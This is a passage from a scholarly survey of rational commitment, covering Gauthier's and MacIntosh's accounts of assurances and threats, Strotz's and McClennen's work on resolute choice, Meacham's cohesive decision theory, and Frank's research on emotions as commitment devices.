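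In MacIntosh's reconstruction (*Retaliation Rationalized*, 1991), Gauthier reasons that since it is rational to intend to retaliate, and nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, retaliation must be rational. Mark Vorobej objected that although the best disposition before an attack is to retaliate, after an attack deterrence has failed and the best disposition is not to. He concluded that both retaliating and intending to retaliate are irrational by Gauthier's own standard.

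Gauthier would answer that people who rechoose their dispositions at every moment can't deter anybody, so it is better to be someone who keeps a disposition once chosen. MacIntosh replies that the same problem arises for the choice of what kind of person to be, because after the attack it is best to be someone who drops dispositions that have stopped working. He makes the same argument about the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player does best to be cooperative until the other player has committed herself, and to change afterwards.

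### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh's own solution keeps standard theory and changes the agent's preferences. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh, 2013), he argues that when intending an act would serve someone's aims but doing it would go against them, it is rational for her to revise those aims first. People facing a Prisoner's Dilemma should come to care more about keeping promises than about what they originally wanted, so that keeping the promise brings them the most utility.

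The problem of changing back afterwards disappears, because a traveller who now cares more about keeping his word than about $1,000 has no reason, given his present preferences, to recover his old ones when he gets to town. He pays because he wants to. Standard theory never had trouble with someone who minds breaking a promise that much, but MacIntosh adds that self-interest can require people to start caring in this way.

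Sobel rejects the idea that a preference is rational if having it benefits the person. Suppose only people who don't want wealth get it. A person who knows this might have a good reason to stop wanting wealth, but Sobel thinks her desire for it could still be perfectly rational, because she might go on wanting it however long she thought about wealth itself. On his view, whether a preference is rational and whether it is rational to cultivate it are separate questions. Parfit draws the same distinction for dispositions, so the same disagreement continues, now about desires rather than acts.

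People may also be unable to revise a preference on demand. MacIntosh's theory covers threats as well as promises, so the leader in Kavka's deterrence case would have to start preferring retaliation to restraint after an attack. Kavka called this change corruption, even when he thought it justified.

### Judging a whole course of action

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) stopped deriving the rationality of each act from the disposition behind it. He starts with an agent whose aim is that her life go as well as possible, and asks which way of deliberating this aim supports. He returns to Hume's two farmers and supposes that one is selling his farm after the harvest. This farmer is a poor liar and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, so to get help he must sincerely assure his neighbour that he will help in return.

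A farmer can't sincerely agree to exchange help with the harvest if he knows that he will have sufficient reason to break the agreement. Gauthier rejects the view that harvesting alone is then the best a rational person can do in his position. He argues that rationality doesn't limit what someone can do, as a bad back does. A rational person can perform many different acts and chooses among them by her reasons. If choosing well by those reasons regularly leaves her worse off by the standard they are based on, something is wrong with the account of reasons.

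He also considers the objection that the farmer may weigh his reasons differently when he gives the assurance and when he has to honour it. But the farmer can foresee this change, and he can't sincerely promise today to help if he knows that next week he will treat the burden of helping as a decisive reason not to.

Finally, the objector suggests, following Parfit, that the farmer should make himself believe something false about rationality. Gauthier thinks this relies on a mistaken comparison between action and belief. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and their truth doesn't depend on how anyone reasons, so a useful belief can still be false. He denies that there is a similar independent standard for individual acts. He judges whether a way of deliberating is rational by its whole effect on the agent's life, including the acts it makes possible, and he counts an act as rational if rational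 deliberation supports it.

This is Gauthier's best answer to Parfit. Parfit finished *Bombs and Coconuts* in 1994 and says he didn't take Gauthier's most recent work into account, but one of his arguments still applies. Gauthier had imagined a demon who rewards certain beliefs about rationality, and had agreed that those beliefs could be false even though holding them was beneficial. So he has to explain why the benefits of a way of deliberating help make it rational when the demon's rewards don't help make a belief true. He can say that the demon rewards people for holding a belief, while a neighbour who helps with the harvest is responding to how the farmer will decide. That is a real difference, but someone who accepts standard theory could grant it and still say that the farmer decides badly.

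Gauthier doesn't think people should honour every assurance. Suppose someone sincerely promises to meet a friend tomorrow, whatever happens, but forgets that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He should break the promise, because the friend would hardly mind. But suppose a buyer offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50. The offer was a mistake, but the buyer should still pay, because the object is worth $100 to him. Nobody would deal with a buyer who felt free to keep his money whenever he decided he had offered too much.

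To distinguish these cases, Gauthier has the agent compare, when the time comes to act, how well her life will go if she honours the assurance with how well it would have gone if she had given none. She should honour it if doing so leaves her at least as well off. Otherwise the assurance has turned out to be foolish, and she should do whatever is now best. The hitchhiker should pay, because even after paying he is far better off than he would have been in the desert.

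The test also implies that people should drink Kavka's toxin. Gauthier suggests that those who find this crazy could instead spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube in their mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. If that were the only way to convince the billionaire, most people would agree that it was worth it. Making up their minds to drink would get them the same money without the horrible night. His critics can accept all this as a reason to *want* to be able to make up one's mind to drink, which Kavka had already said.

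### Assurances and threats

The new test gives very different results for threats. Gauthier imagines two neighbours who share the upkeep of a lane. The one who lives further along it decides to stop contributing, expecting the other to maintain the shared part anyway. The other threatens to let the lane go to ruin.

Suppose the lane is worth 5 to each of them and costs 4 to maintain. If they share the work, each gets 3. If one does it alone, he gets 1 and the other gets 5. If nobody does it, both get 0. A threat that works raises the threatener's payoff from 1 to 3. But if it fails and he carries it out, he gets 0 instead of the 1 he would have had without making it. Honouring an assurance normally leaves a person better off than giving none, while carrying out a failed threat normally leaves him worse off than making none. By Gauthier's test, carrying out this failed threat is irrational,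 and a rational agent who knows this can't sincerely make the threat.

Gauthier had defended nuclear deterrence more than once and now concluded that his argument had been mistaken. When a threat fails, the person who made it learns that making it was not to her advantage. If she then carries it out, she ignores what she has learned. Someone whose assurance has worked does not learn this, because the neighbour helped as she had hoped.

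Gauthier's theory supports promises and rules out threats, which many people will welcome, but he points out that its test also rules out some useful assurances. In his example, your neighbour gets 10 if you help each other, 9 if neither helps, and 0 if he helps and you don't. You get 5 if neither helps. Helping each other is worth 8 to you with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, and you find out which only after he has helped.

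An unconditional assurance is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to you, which is better than 5, and it guarantees your neighbour 10. But if you are unlucky, honouring it will leave you with 0, whereas you would have had 5 without it, so honouring it fails the test. Your neighbour can work this out. An assurance that holds only when you are lucky is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to him, which is less than 9, so he stays at home.

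MacIntosh says an assurance like this has the structure of a threat. So Gauthier's test separates commitments that people expect to be glad of even when they have to carry them out from commitments that are good bets but might go badly. It doesn't distinguish helping from harming. MacIntosh also finds it odd that people who badly want to prevent a massacre can't rationally deter one, and that their dislike of massacres is the reason.

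Gauthier softens the result by considering policies. A firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. A particular act of retaliation may cost the firm more than it gains, even allowing for reputation, but the firm can still be better off than it would have been without the policy. If you expect to make ten deals like the risky one above, a policy of always honouring your assurances should bring you about 64, compared with 50 from making none. You can therefore honour a deal that turns out badly and still be better off for having the policy.

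The policy can't include what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would ruin the person who carried it out. No earlier benefits could make up for that, so she would wish she had never adopted the policy. Gauthier also suggests that fully rational people may not make threats at all, because the rational response to someone who threatens them may be a policy of resisting threats.

Gauthier acknowledges that the contrast between assurances and threats mostly disappears once he allows policies. A great deal then depends on how broadly an agent frames her commitments. If two firms face the same price cut and the same costs, retaliation could be rational for the one that adopted a general policy but not for the one that made a single threat.

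Parfit's coconut case also becomes a problem again. If a policy of ignoring threats saved the man's life last year, he is better off for having had it even if he dies for the coconut today, because without it he would have died a year ago. By Gauthier's test, it seems he should refuse to give in. Parfit admits that this kind of loyalty to a past benefit has some appeal when the commitment is a promise. That may be because someone gave something up in return, as the driver did. But Gauthier deliberately speaks of assurances rather than promises to leave out moral considerations, so he can't use this difference.

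He also concedes that his theory doesn't fully achieve what he wanted. Someone might benefit from making an apocalyptic threat but be unable to make it, because she knows she wouldn't carry it out. On his earlier view, which let the original plan decide, she could make the threat, but if it failed she would knowingly bring disaster on herself. Because expectations change over time, he concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent who follows them will do best as judged from every point in time.

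### The restatement of 2013

Gauthier's article "Twenty-Five On" appeared in a 2013 symposium on *Morals by Agreement* in the journal *Ethics*. In it, he no longer described cooperation as constrained maximization. That phrase suggests that rational people maximize unless something holds them back, which makes every kept agreement look like an exception that needs defending. Gauthier now denied that rational agents would treat direct maximization as the default. He still held that it can be rational to take less than one could get.

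This makes the theory more consistent, but it won't persuade someone who starts from maximizing. In 1986 Gauthier tried to show such a person that, by her own standard, she would do better with another disposition. If she now asks why she shouldn't take the most she can get, he has to defend a different starting point.

Gauthier also defended relying on an agreement that nobody has made, since a whole society can't sit down and bargain over its rules. He argued that if people follow the principles they would have agreed to, their society comes as close as it can to being a voluntary association. But the driver took the hitchhiker home because of what he told her, and someone who only *would* have agreed hasn't given anybody an assurance. There are also many other bargains that she would have accepted in some situation and doesn't feel bound by. People who care about living in a voluntary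 society may have a good reason to treat this bargain differently, but the Foole might not care about that.

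## Sticking to a plan one would now rather drop, 1955–2023

People sometimes want to drop a plan that, unlike a promise, nobody else relies on, such as saving part of each month's pay. Dropping it would not deceive or disappoint anyone else, so such cases make it easier to see whether a plan by itself gives a person a reason to act.

### Strotz's consumer

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a consumer who has a fixed stock of goods to spread over time. At date τ she ranks the possible paths of consumption C(t) by

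$$\Phi_\tau=\int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]\,dt$$

Here u is the utility of what she consumes at a given date, and λ is the weight she gives that date, which depends on how far away it is. Her best plan spreads the stock so that one more unit would add the same weighted utility at every date. Strotz asked whether she would follow this plan if she were free to reconsider it and nothing unexpected happened to her tastes or means. He found that she generally wouldn't, because when she reconsiders, she weights each date by its distance from the new present.

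Suppose she gives this year a weight of 1, next year 0.5 and the year after 0.4, and that utility is the logarithm of consumption, so she does best by dividing the stock in proportion to the weights. With 190 units, she plans to consume 100, then 50, then 40. A year later she has 90 units left, but the current year now has a weight of 1 and the next one 0.5, so she consumes 60 instead of the planned 50 and leaves 30. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 she would keep to her plan, because she would always count each year half as much as the one before. Strotz proved that she is sure to keep to her plans only if she discounts at a constant rate, with λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k.

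He called people who never learn to deal with this conflict spendthrifts. Someone who sees it coming can precommit, or can settle for what he called consistent planning, choosing the best plan among those she will actually follow. His examples of precommitment include Christmas savings clubs that paid poor interest, and his own choice to take his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought such devices would be more common if people were surer of what they would later want and be able to do. Their uncertainty gives them reason to keep their options open.

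Strotz did not think it rational to keep to a plan just because it used to be the best one.

### Three ways through one tree

Thoma gives an example in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017). Someone on her coffee break can watch no television, or watch one episode of a series and then decide whether to watch a second. One episode would make the break more interesting and still leave time for her work, but if she watches two, the work won't get done. Her preferences shift after the first episode and shift back after the second. Thoma gives only the order of these preferences. The following utilities are illustrative and fit that order.

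| | At the start | After one episode | After the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| No television | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| One episode | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Two episodes | 2 | 9 | 2 |

A *myopic* chooser picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether she will carry it out. She starts the first episode intending to stop, but watches the second as well and ends up with an outcome she valued at 2 at the start. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts that one episode will lead to two. She leaves the television off because she values that at 5 and watching two episodes at only 2. A *resolute* chooser plans to watch one episode, does so, and gets 8.

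In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen traced the distinction between myopic and sophisticated choice to Strotz and argued for resolute choice instead. The sophisticated chooser would give up to 3 units for a television that switched itself off after one episode. If she can't get one, she misses the programme altogether. The resolute chooser watches her one episode without needing such a television. She also does better than the sophisticated chooser by her preferences at each moment. Before and after the break she gets 8 rather than 5, and while she is tempted she gets 6 rather than 3, although she could get 9 at that point by giving in.

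### Separability

The sophisticated chooser obeys a rule called *separability*, under which a choice at any point in a decision tree should be what it would be if the tree began there. Earlier plans then matter only through their effects on what can still happen. After one episode, two outcomes are left, worth 9 and 6, and she takes the 9.

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond used this way of thinking to derive expected utility theory from more basic assumptions. He assumed that what an agent ends up choosing depends only on the consequences available in a decision tree, not on the order of the choices. He also assumed that an agent behaves in part of a tree as it would if that part were the whole tree.

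To see what this rules out, suppose someone would rather have $3,000 for certain than an 80% chance of $4,000, but would rather have a 20% chance of $4,000 than a 25% chance of $3,000. Many people have both preferences. Expected utility theory forbids the combination. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference means that

$$u(3{,}000) > 0.8\,u(4{,}000)$$

and multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

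$$0.25\,u(3{,}000) > 0.2\,u(4{,}000)$$

which contradicts the second.

She now plays a game that has a 75% chance of ending at once and leaving her with nothing. If it continues, she chooses between $3,000 and the 80% gamble on $4,000. At the start, this amounts to a choice between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, so she plans to gamble. If the game continues, under separability she chooses as though it had only just begun, and she takes the $3,000. If she had been forced to decide at the start, she would have gambled. The same prospects were available either way, so she violates Hammond's requirement.

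Hammond showed that if the requirement applies to every finite tree, an agent's preferences must form a consistent ranking and satisfy the *independence axiom*, under which an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when everything else stays the same. If the preferences are also continuous, the agent must maximize expected utility. Hammond's *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) still uses finite trees of every shape, along with the smaller trees that continue from each point in them.

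McClennen agreed that it shouldn't matter whether the agent decides at the start or later, but he rejected separability. If the game continues, his resolute chooser gambles because that was her plan. She violates the independence axiom without planning one thing and doing another. A sophisticated chooser with the same preferences would pay a small fee to decide at the start. McClennen counts this fee against separability, but someone who accepts Hammond's argument can count it against the preferences.

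The fee alone can't settle which of them is right. McClennen has shown that the derivation will not persuade anyone who doesn't already accept separability. But once the game has continued, his resolute chooser has escaped the 75% risk and would rather have the $3,000 than the gamble. She has to explain why the risk she used to face should make any difference. If she answers that she planned to gamble, she still has to explain why she should follow that plan.

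If someone maximizes expected utility, has stable preferences and revises her probabilities in the usual way, she doesn't face this problem in a finite tree of her own choices, because the plan that was best at the start stays best as she carries it out. The hitchhiker has stable preferences too, but his case also involves a driver who acts on a prediction of what he will do later.

### The charge that resolve is redundant or irrational

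Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022) introduces the subject with a general objection. A commitment is redundant if the person still prefers the act she is committed to, and keeping it seems irrational if she now prefers something else.

Making a resolution might change what the television viewer wants, so that after one episode she would rather keep her resolution than watch another. Standard theory already recommends stopping in that case, just as it recommends that MacIntosh's traveller keep his word once he cares more about it than about $1,000. Resolute choice differs from standard theory only if she would still rather watch the second episode and stops anyway.

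Some theorists deny that anyone can stick to a plan they would now rather drop. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) discusses a modern Ulysses whose walk home from the office passes a bar called the Sirens. He wants to go home to dinner but expects to change his mind when his friends call out to him. On Jon Elster's view, preferring an option means choosing it when it is available, so Ulysses can't walk past the bar once he prefers to go in, and he should take another route. Scott Shapiro suggests that a genuine decision works like such a detour, because once Ulysses has decided to go home, entering the bar is no longer open to him.

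Verbeek replies that deciding would then always prevent weakness of will. If Ulysses spent the evening in the bar, Shapiro would have to say that he had never really decided to go home, and nobody could criticise him for abandoning his decision. Verbeek and Andreou both treat preferences as comparative judgements, not as choices. On that view, Ulysses can judge that the bar would be better and still walk past it. This shows that he can act against his preference, but not that doing so would be rational.

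### Whose preferences set the standard

Gauthier's test for assurances might supply the missing reason. Under this test, an agent should carry out her plan if she will do at least as well as she would have done without the assurance. If the viewer had made no resolution, she would have chosen in the sophisticated way and watched nothing, which she values at 3 after the first episode. Stopping as she resolved to is worth 6, so by this test she should stop.

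According to Thoma, Gauthier recommends his test because agents who use it do best by their own standards. Thoma objects that the viewer's standards have changed. At the start, a method of deliberation that leads her to watch only one episode looks best. After that episode, a method that lets her watch both looks better, since it gets her 9. Evaluating whole methods doesn't avoid the problem of temptation, because she is now tempted to prefer a different method.

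In 1997 Gauthier suggested relying on the preferences people have about similar choices in the future. The viewer may want a second episode today but want to stop after one tomorrow. Thoma answers that the viewer would most like a rule of stopping after one episode, with an exception for today. The viewer may dislike making exceptions, but the idea of taking suitable means to one's ends doesn't require her to dislike them.

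McClennen compared resolve to cooperation between the stages of a person's life. All the viewer's stages prefer one episode to none, so each gains if they cooperate. Thoma thinks the comparison fails however one understands these stages. If they are separate agents, the later one never agreed to anything. She is like a farmer whose neighbour, hoping for help in return, harvested the rest of his field unasked while he was on a break. If they are the same agent, she has changed her mind, and there is no point in keeping an agreement for someone who no longer wants it. A farmer who had promised help wouldn't force it on a neighbour who had come to dislike him and preferred to work alone.

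These objections don't apply to the hitchhiker, whose preferences stay the same throughout. He prefers keeping the $1,000 to paying it, and he prefers being rescued and paying to being left behind. Gauthier can therefore judge different ways of deciding by a single set of preferences, and Thoma leaves open whether Gauthier's argument works for promises of this kind. Arguments about promises don't automatically carry over to private resolutions, even though keeping either one involves doing something one would now rather not do.

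Thoma also questions the assumption that an agent's current preferences are the standard of rational action, since they might misrepresent what the agent really cares about. If her deeper concerns consistently favour watching one episode, she has an ordinary reason to stop after one and needs no theory of resolve. If those concerns change too, the earlier difficulties return. In a special case, her concerns don't settle whether work or entertainment matters more, so either ranking is acceptable. Switching between rankings could leave her watching nothing, which both rank below watching one episode, so she has reason to pick one ranking and keep to it.

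A temporary preference isn't always mistaken. Thoma mentions a case of Andreou's in which a woman resolves to give birth without an epidural and then asks for one during labour. Her preference during labour may represent her concerns better than her earlier resolution did.

Verbeek also bases the authority of a decision partly on how far a person can trust his later judgement. Ulysses has reason to decide early because he doubts that he will weigh his options well once he is outside the bar. Mark, who is 11 and finds girls repulsive, can see that slightly older boys like them. He shouldn't resolve to avoid girls for ever, because he has no reason to think that his judgement at 16 will be worse than it is now. The distinction is sensible, but it gives the hitchhiker no reason to pay, since nothing clouds his judgement in town.

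### Bratman's regret test and Holton's resolutions

Michael Bratman's theory of plans starts from people's limited time and reasoning ability. As Verbeek explains it, people settle the main points early and leave the details for later. Someone who plans to attend a conference still has to choose how to get there, but no longer considers going to a faculty meeting on the same day. Plans can narrow choices in this way only if people don't keep reopening them, so a planner should normally reconsider only when she learns something new.

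The viewer learns nothing new from the first episode, but it leaves her wanting another. Bratman proposed a test of regret for such cases in the late 1990s. Roughly, a person should stick to her plan if, once it is over, she would be glad to have done so and would regret having given it up. After her break, the viewer values one episode at 8 and two at 2, so she would be glad to have stopped, and by this test she should stop.

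Someone who drank Kavka's toxin would afterwards wish he had poured it away. Bratman's test therefore supports resisting temptation but does not require drinking the toxin, whereas Gauthier's supports both.

Bratman's test gives the hitchhiker no reason to pay either. A week later, he is glad that the driver rescued him, but the payment didn't cause the rescue, and unless he cares about keeping his word, he would rather have kept the $1,000. The test works well for private temptations because the person who resists them also enjoys the result. When the benefit of a commitment comes from someone else's earlier response to it, the person who made the commitment may not be glad later to have kept it.

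Bratman also has to explain why a person's later feelings should count now. According to Thoma, instrumental rationality doesn't require people to serve preferences they will have later but don't care about now. Most people care to some extent how they will look back on their decisions, but if the viewer cared enough, she would already prefer to stop.

The philosopher Richard Holton concentrates on whether to reconsider at all. He describes a resolution as an intention that someone forms partly to withstand desires she expects to have later, and weakness of will as giving up resolutions too readily. Temptation often changes people's judgement about what is best, so someone who reconsiders while tempted is likely to give in. A habit of not reconsidering can therefore be reasonable. The viewer turns off the television without comparing 9 with 6, so she avoids concluding that the second episode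 is better and then having to act against that conclusion.

This is a realistic account of how people stop watching television or give up smoking, but it leaves open what the viewer should do if she reconsiders, perhaps because a friend asks whether she really wants to stop. The main argument for the habit doesn't apply to the hitchhiker, because reconsidering in town wouldn't distort his view of his interests. He might still pay out of habit, and the habit would be good for him to have, because a driver who recognised it would pick him up. Parfit would say that this doesn't make the payment rational.

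Andreou is more optimistic about resolve. She thinks a rational agent can stick to a plan that conflicts with her current preferences, and draws on arguments about not reconsidering and about beneficial ways of deliberating. If she is right, going to the trouble of precommitting may be "needlessly roundabout", and agents would need precommitment devices only to make up for an irrational lack of resolve. She also points out that suitable devices are often hard to find, and that a procrastinator who is serious about her goals may put off setting one up.

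One of Andreou's examples is a person saving for retirement in small amounts. Each day she would rather spend the money and save on other days, since one day's contribution makes hardly any difference. But she would rather save every day than never save, so her daily choices have the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Satan's apple

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe a similar problem with infinitely many choices, in which the agent's preferences never change. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a finite time. She likes apple, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden.

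In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) values the pieces at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion at −10. Eve is expelled only if she takes infinitely many pieces. Taking any given piece therefore gains her its value whatever she does about the others, because one piece can't change whether the total is finite or infinite. If she believes that no choice affects her later choices, standard theory implies that she should take them all, which leaves her with 1 − 10 = −9. Refusing every piece would have given her 0, and taking only the first hundred would have given her almost 1.

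An ordinary plan to stop after a million pieces doesn't help Eve, because when Satan offers her the next one, she will do better to take it. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is then rationally required to get herself expelled. To make this easier to believe, they replace her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. The adviser for piece 37 can't influence the others, so he should tell her to take his piece.

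If Eve could irrevocably bind herself to stop after a million pieces, she would do so and be fine. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she has not been irrational and suffers because she cannot bind herself. They also deny that her choices are irrational as a group, because decision-makers only face particular decisions at particular times.

The example casts doubt on arguments that use avoidable losses to show that someone's preferences are irrational. One such argument uses a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look acceptable to an agent but together leave her worse off. Bartha, Barker and Hájek point out in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* that agents in cases like Eve's are open to a money pump although their preferences have no obvious fault. They argue that if binding and similar solutions fail, money pump arguments don't establish irrationality.

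### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

Meacham generalises this defence of Eve into the *Binding Principle*, on which a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He shows that accepting this principle would affect several other disputes.

One argument against CDT is that two-boxers in Newcomb's problem end up poor. Defenders of CDT reply that followers of EDT also do badly in some cases, such as betting on baseball after a perfect predictor has told them whether they will win. But a follower of EDT who could bind herself would commit to betting on the Yankees before hearing the prediction, so under the Binding Principle her losses wouldn't count against EDT. The principle wouldn't excuse the losses of a follower of CDT in Newcomb's problem if the prediction had been made before she was born, because she would see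 no causal benefit in binding herself to take one box.

The principle would also protect CDT from another objection. A man halfway between Damascus and Aleppo knows that Death has predicted which city he will be in and is waiting there. As he walks towards either city, he becomes more confident that Death is in that one, so he turns round. He wanders in the desert until he has just enough time to reach a city before nightfall, although he would have liked to spend those hours resting. If he could bind himself to one city, he would go straight there.

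Meacham rejects the Binding Principle because letting agents bind themselves changes the problem. If a theory gives bad advice to people who can't bind themselves, the good advice it would give to people who can is no defence. He compares this with letting the man in Death in Damascus choose his city by a coin toss that Death can't predict. The coin gives him an even chance of survival, but that doesn't show that the theory's advice was good when he had no coin.

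Eve's defenders would have a better excuse if no decision theory could help agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham shows that this isn't so by constructing one that does, which he calls *cohesive decision theory*. A comprehensive strategy, S, specifies an act for every decision problem the agent might face. She ranks strategies by

$$CoEU(S)=\sum_i ic(w_i : S)\,iu(w_i)$$

where iu(wᵢ) is the initial utility of the possible world wᵢ, and ic(wᵢ : S) is the initial probability of that world given that she follows S, which can have an evidential or a causal reading. In each situation she does what the best strategy prescribes. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do, without needing to have made a plan or to have unusual willpower.

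Cohesive decision theory allows Eve to stop after finitely many pieces. It also favours paying the driver, since a strategy of paying gets the hitchhiker rescued. (Updateless decision theory, which picks the policy that looked best before the agent's observations, is based on a similar idea.)

People often object that an agent should act on what she believes now. Meacham answers that a strategy already takes account of new information, because it can prescribe different acts for different beliefs. He argues that requiring the agent to judge the strategy by her current beliefs as well assumes that standard theory is correct. But he has to say which beliefs count as initial. He prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence, because using the ones she happened to have first in life seems arbitrary. His theory therefore depends on a disputed idea about where rational belief starts.

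Meacham finds theories of this kind attractive but admits they have strange results. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the evidential form of his theory implies that people should leave a visible $1,000 behind. It also implies that an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar should go there, even though she expects to start drinking, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. Strotz's consistent planner would stay at home, which seems wiser.

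Schwenkler and Bierson, in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, ask when it is reasonable to plan around one's own expected failure. Someone who knows she will probably say something cruel if she telephones her mother on Mother's Day may send a card instead. But Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets, shouldn't reveal a friend's secret now just because he will probably reveal it later and can gain something by doing so today. Schwenkler and Bierson explain the difference by distinguishing good and bad outcomes, which people can weigh against one another, from rules, rights and promises, which limit the options people may consider. By that distinction, an alcoholic may stay away from bars, but no one may break a promise early on the grounds that she would probably have broken it anyway.

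## Whether people keep promises, and whether it pays, 1987–2026

Most people keep some promises they would profit from breaking, and many can't lie without showing some unease. The economist Robert Frank thought these facts were connected. In Parfit's story, a blush is bad luck for the hitchhiker because it gives away his lie. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, points out that being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage where trust matters.

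### A conscience that others can partly see

Economists usually take people's tastes as given. Frank asked which tastes would benefit a person most when some gains go only to people who can commit to acts that will later look unattractive.

Suppose people pair up for business ventures. Two honest partners get 4 each, and two cheats get 2 each. When a cheat pairs with an honest person, the cheat gets 6 and the honest person gets 0. Honest people have a conscience that makes cheating too unpleasant to consider. If nobody can tell the two kinds apart, cheats earn 2 more on average whatever the mix of people, and honesty dies out. If everyone can tell at a glance, honest people deal only with one another and earn 4, while cheats have to pair with other cheats and earn 2.

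Frank was most interested in cases where telling honest people from cheats takes effort. Suppose an honest person gets a payoff of 4 with an honest partner and 0 with a cheat, and checking partners reduces the payoff by 1. An honest person who checks then gets 3. One who doesn't gets, on average, 4 times the share of honest people in the population, so checking is worthwhile only if that share is below three-quarters. Below that point, honest people check and do better than cheats, so honesty spreads. Above it, nobody checks and cheating spreads. The population settles at about three-quarters honest. Gauthier wanted his constrained disposition to be the rational one for people in general, but in Frank's model a minority of cheats does as well as everyone else.

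Frank's 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*, extended the argument to other emotions. According to Collins's summary, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (2012), guilt keeps people from cheating even when they calculate that cheating would benefit them, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when they calculate that doing so would leave them worse off. A bad temper can therefore make threats credible, including threats that Gauthier's test would rule out, just as a conscience makes promises credible.

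The book also explains why a good reputation might be evidence of a conscience. A clever cheat behaves well whenever someone might catch him, so in principle his record could look as good as an honest person's. But people, like Strotz's consumer, give too much weight to immediate rewards and will sometimes cheat when it is foolish to. Guilt is also immediate, so it helps to counteract the temptation.

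Like MacIntosh's traveller, Frank's honest people follow standard theory and keep their word because they want to, but they don't choose this preference for its benefits. *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) argues that emotions can serve as commitment devices in assurance games, where each player wants to cooperate if the other will, but not in Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the example above, if guilt takes 3 off the payoff from cheating an honest partner, the cheat gets 3 instead of 6, which is less than the 4 he would get from honesty. Two people who both feel this way are in an assurance game rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they still need some reason to expect honesty from each other.

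### Which preferences survive

Frank's argument belongs to the indirect evolutionary approach in economics, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. In this approach, people choose whatever suits their preferences, but how far a preference spreads depends on the material payoffs it brings. A taste for keeping promises can therefore spread even though keeping each promise means giving up some material gain, provided other people respond to the taste.

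The two firms from the discussion of Stackelberg illustrate this. Each normally produces 4 units and earns 16. Suppose one owner is so fond of size that he always produces 6. A rival who can see this cuts back to 3, and the owner earns 18. A rival who can't see it still produces 4, which pushes the price down to 2, and the owner earns only 12. (Two such owners who meet earn nothing, so the taste can't take over completely.)

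In a general treatment published in 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found that if people can see one another's preferences, a stable outcome has to be efficient. In the example, each firm would produce 3 units and earn 18. If the outcome were inefficient, newcomers who recognised one another could cooperate among themselves, otherwise behave like everyone else, and so do better than the existing population. If preferences are invisible, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, and a taste for cooperation that lowers one's own payoff has no advantage. Most of these results still hold when preferences are almost always or almost never visible. But some inefficient equilibria that are stable when preferences are invisible may become unstable when people have even a tiny chance of seeing one another's preferences.

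How visible a conscience needs to be depends on what is at stake. Suppose that, with probability v, the driver can tell whether a traveller would pay. She refuses those she knows would not pay and takes everyone else. A traveller who pays always gets home and ends up with 999,000. One who doesn't pay gets home with probability 1 − v and averages 1,000,000(1 − v). Being someone who pays is therefore better if v is above 0.001. Even a conscience the driver could rarely detect would be worth having, because it saves the hitchhiker's life for $1,000. Keeping an everyday promise brings a smaller benefit and sacrifices a larger share of it, so a conscience must be easier to detect to be worth having.

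### Predicting what a stranger will do

In 1993 Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested how well people predict whether others will cooperate. Strangers talked in groups of three for up to half an hour. Each person then played a single Prisoner's Dilemma in private with each of the other two and predicted what each would do. The players could discuss the game and make promises, but nobody could enforce them.

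Most players cooperated, so always predicting cooperation would have been right most of the time. Predictions of defection are more informative. More than half of the players whom a partner expected to defect did so, about twice the rate among all players. This is clearly better than guessing, but partners still expected most defectors to cooperate. They trusted cooperators about one and a half times as often as defectors. With payoffs like these, that ratio must exceed two for constraint to be advantageous under Gauthier's condition, even when nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer.

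Later tests also found that people have some ability to predict cooperation. In a study published in 2012, Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven showed people recordings of a television game structured like a Prisoner's Dilemma. On average, viewers' estimates of the chance of cooperation were only 7 percentage points higher for contestants who cooperated than for those who didn't. Viewers rightly treated a volunteered promise as a sign of cooperation. In 2016 Adam Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay reported that pairs of strangers predicted each other's choices better than chance if they knew about the game before they talked, but not if they learned of it only afterwards. People may therefore be detecting an intention about a particular choice rather than a general trait visible in the face. That would be enough for the driver, who asks about a particular payment, but it gives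 less support to the idea that people can see good character in others.

### Promises in a partnership

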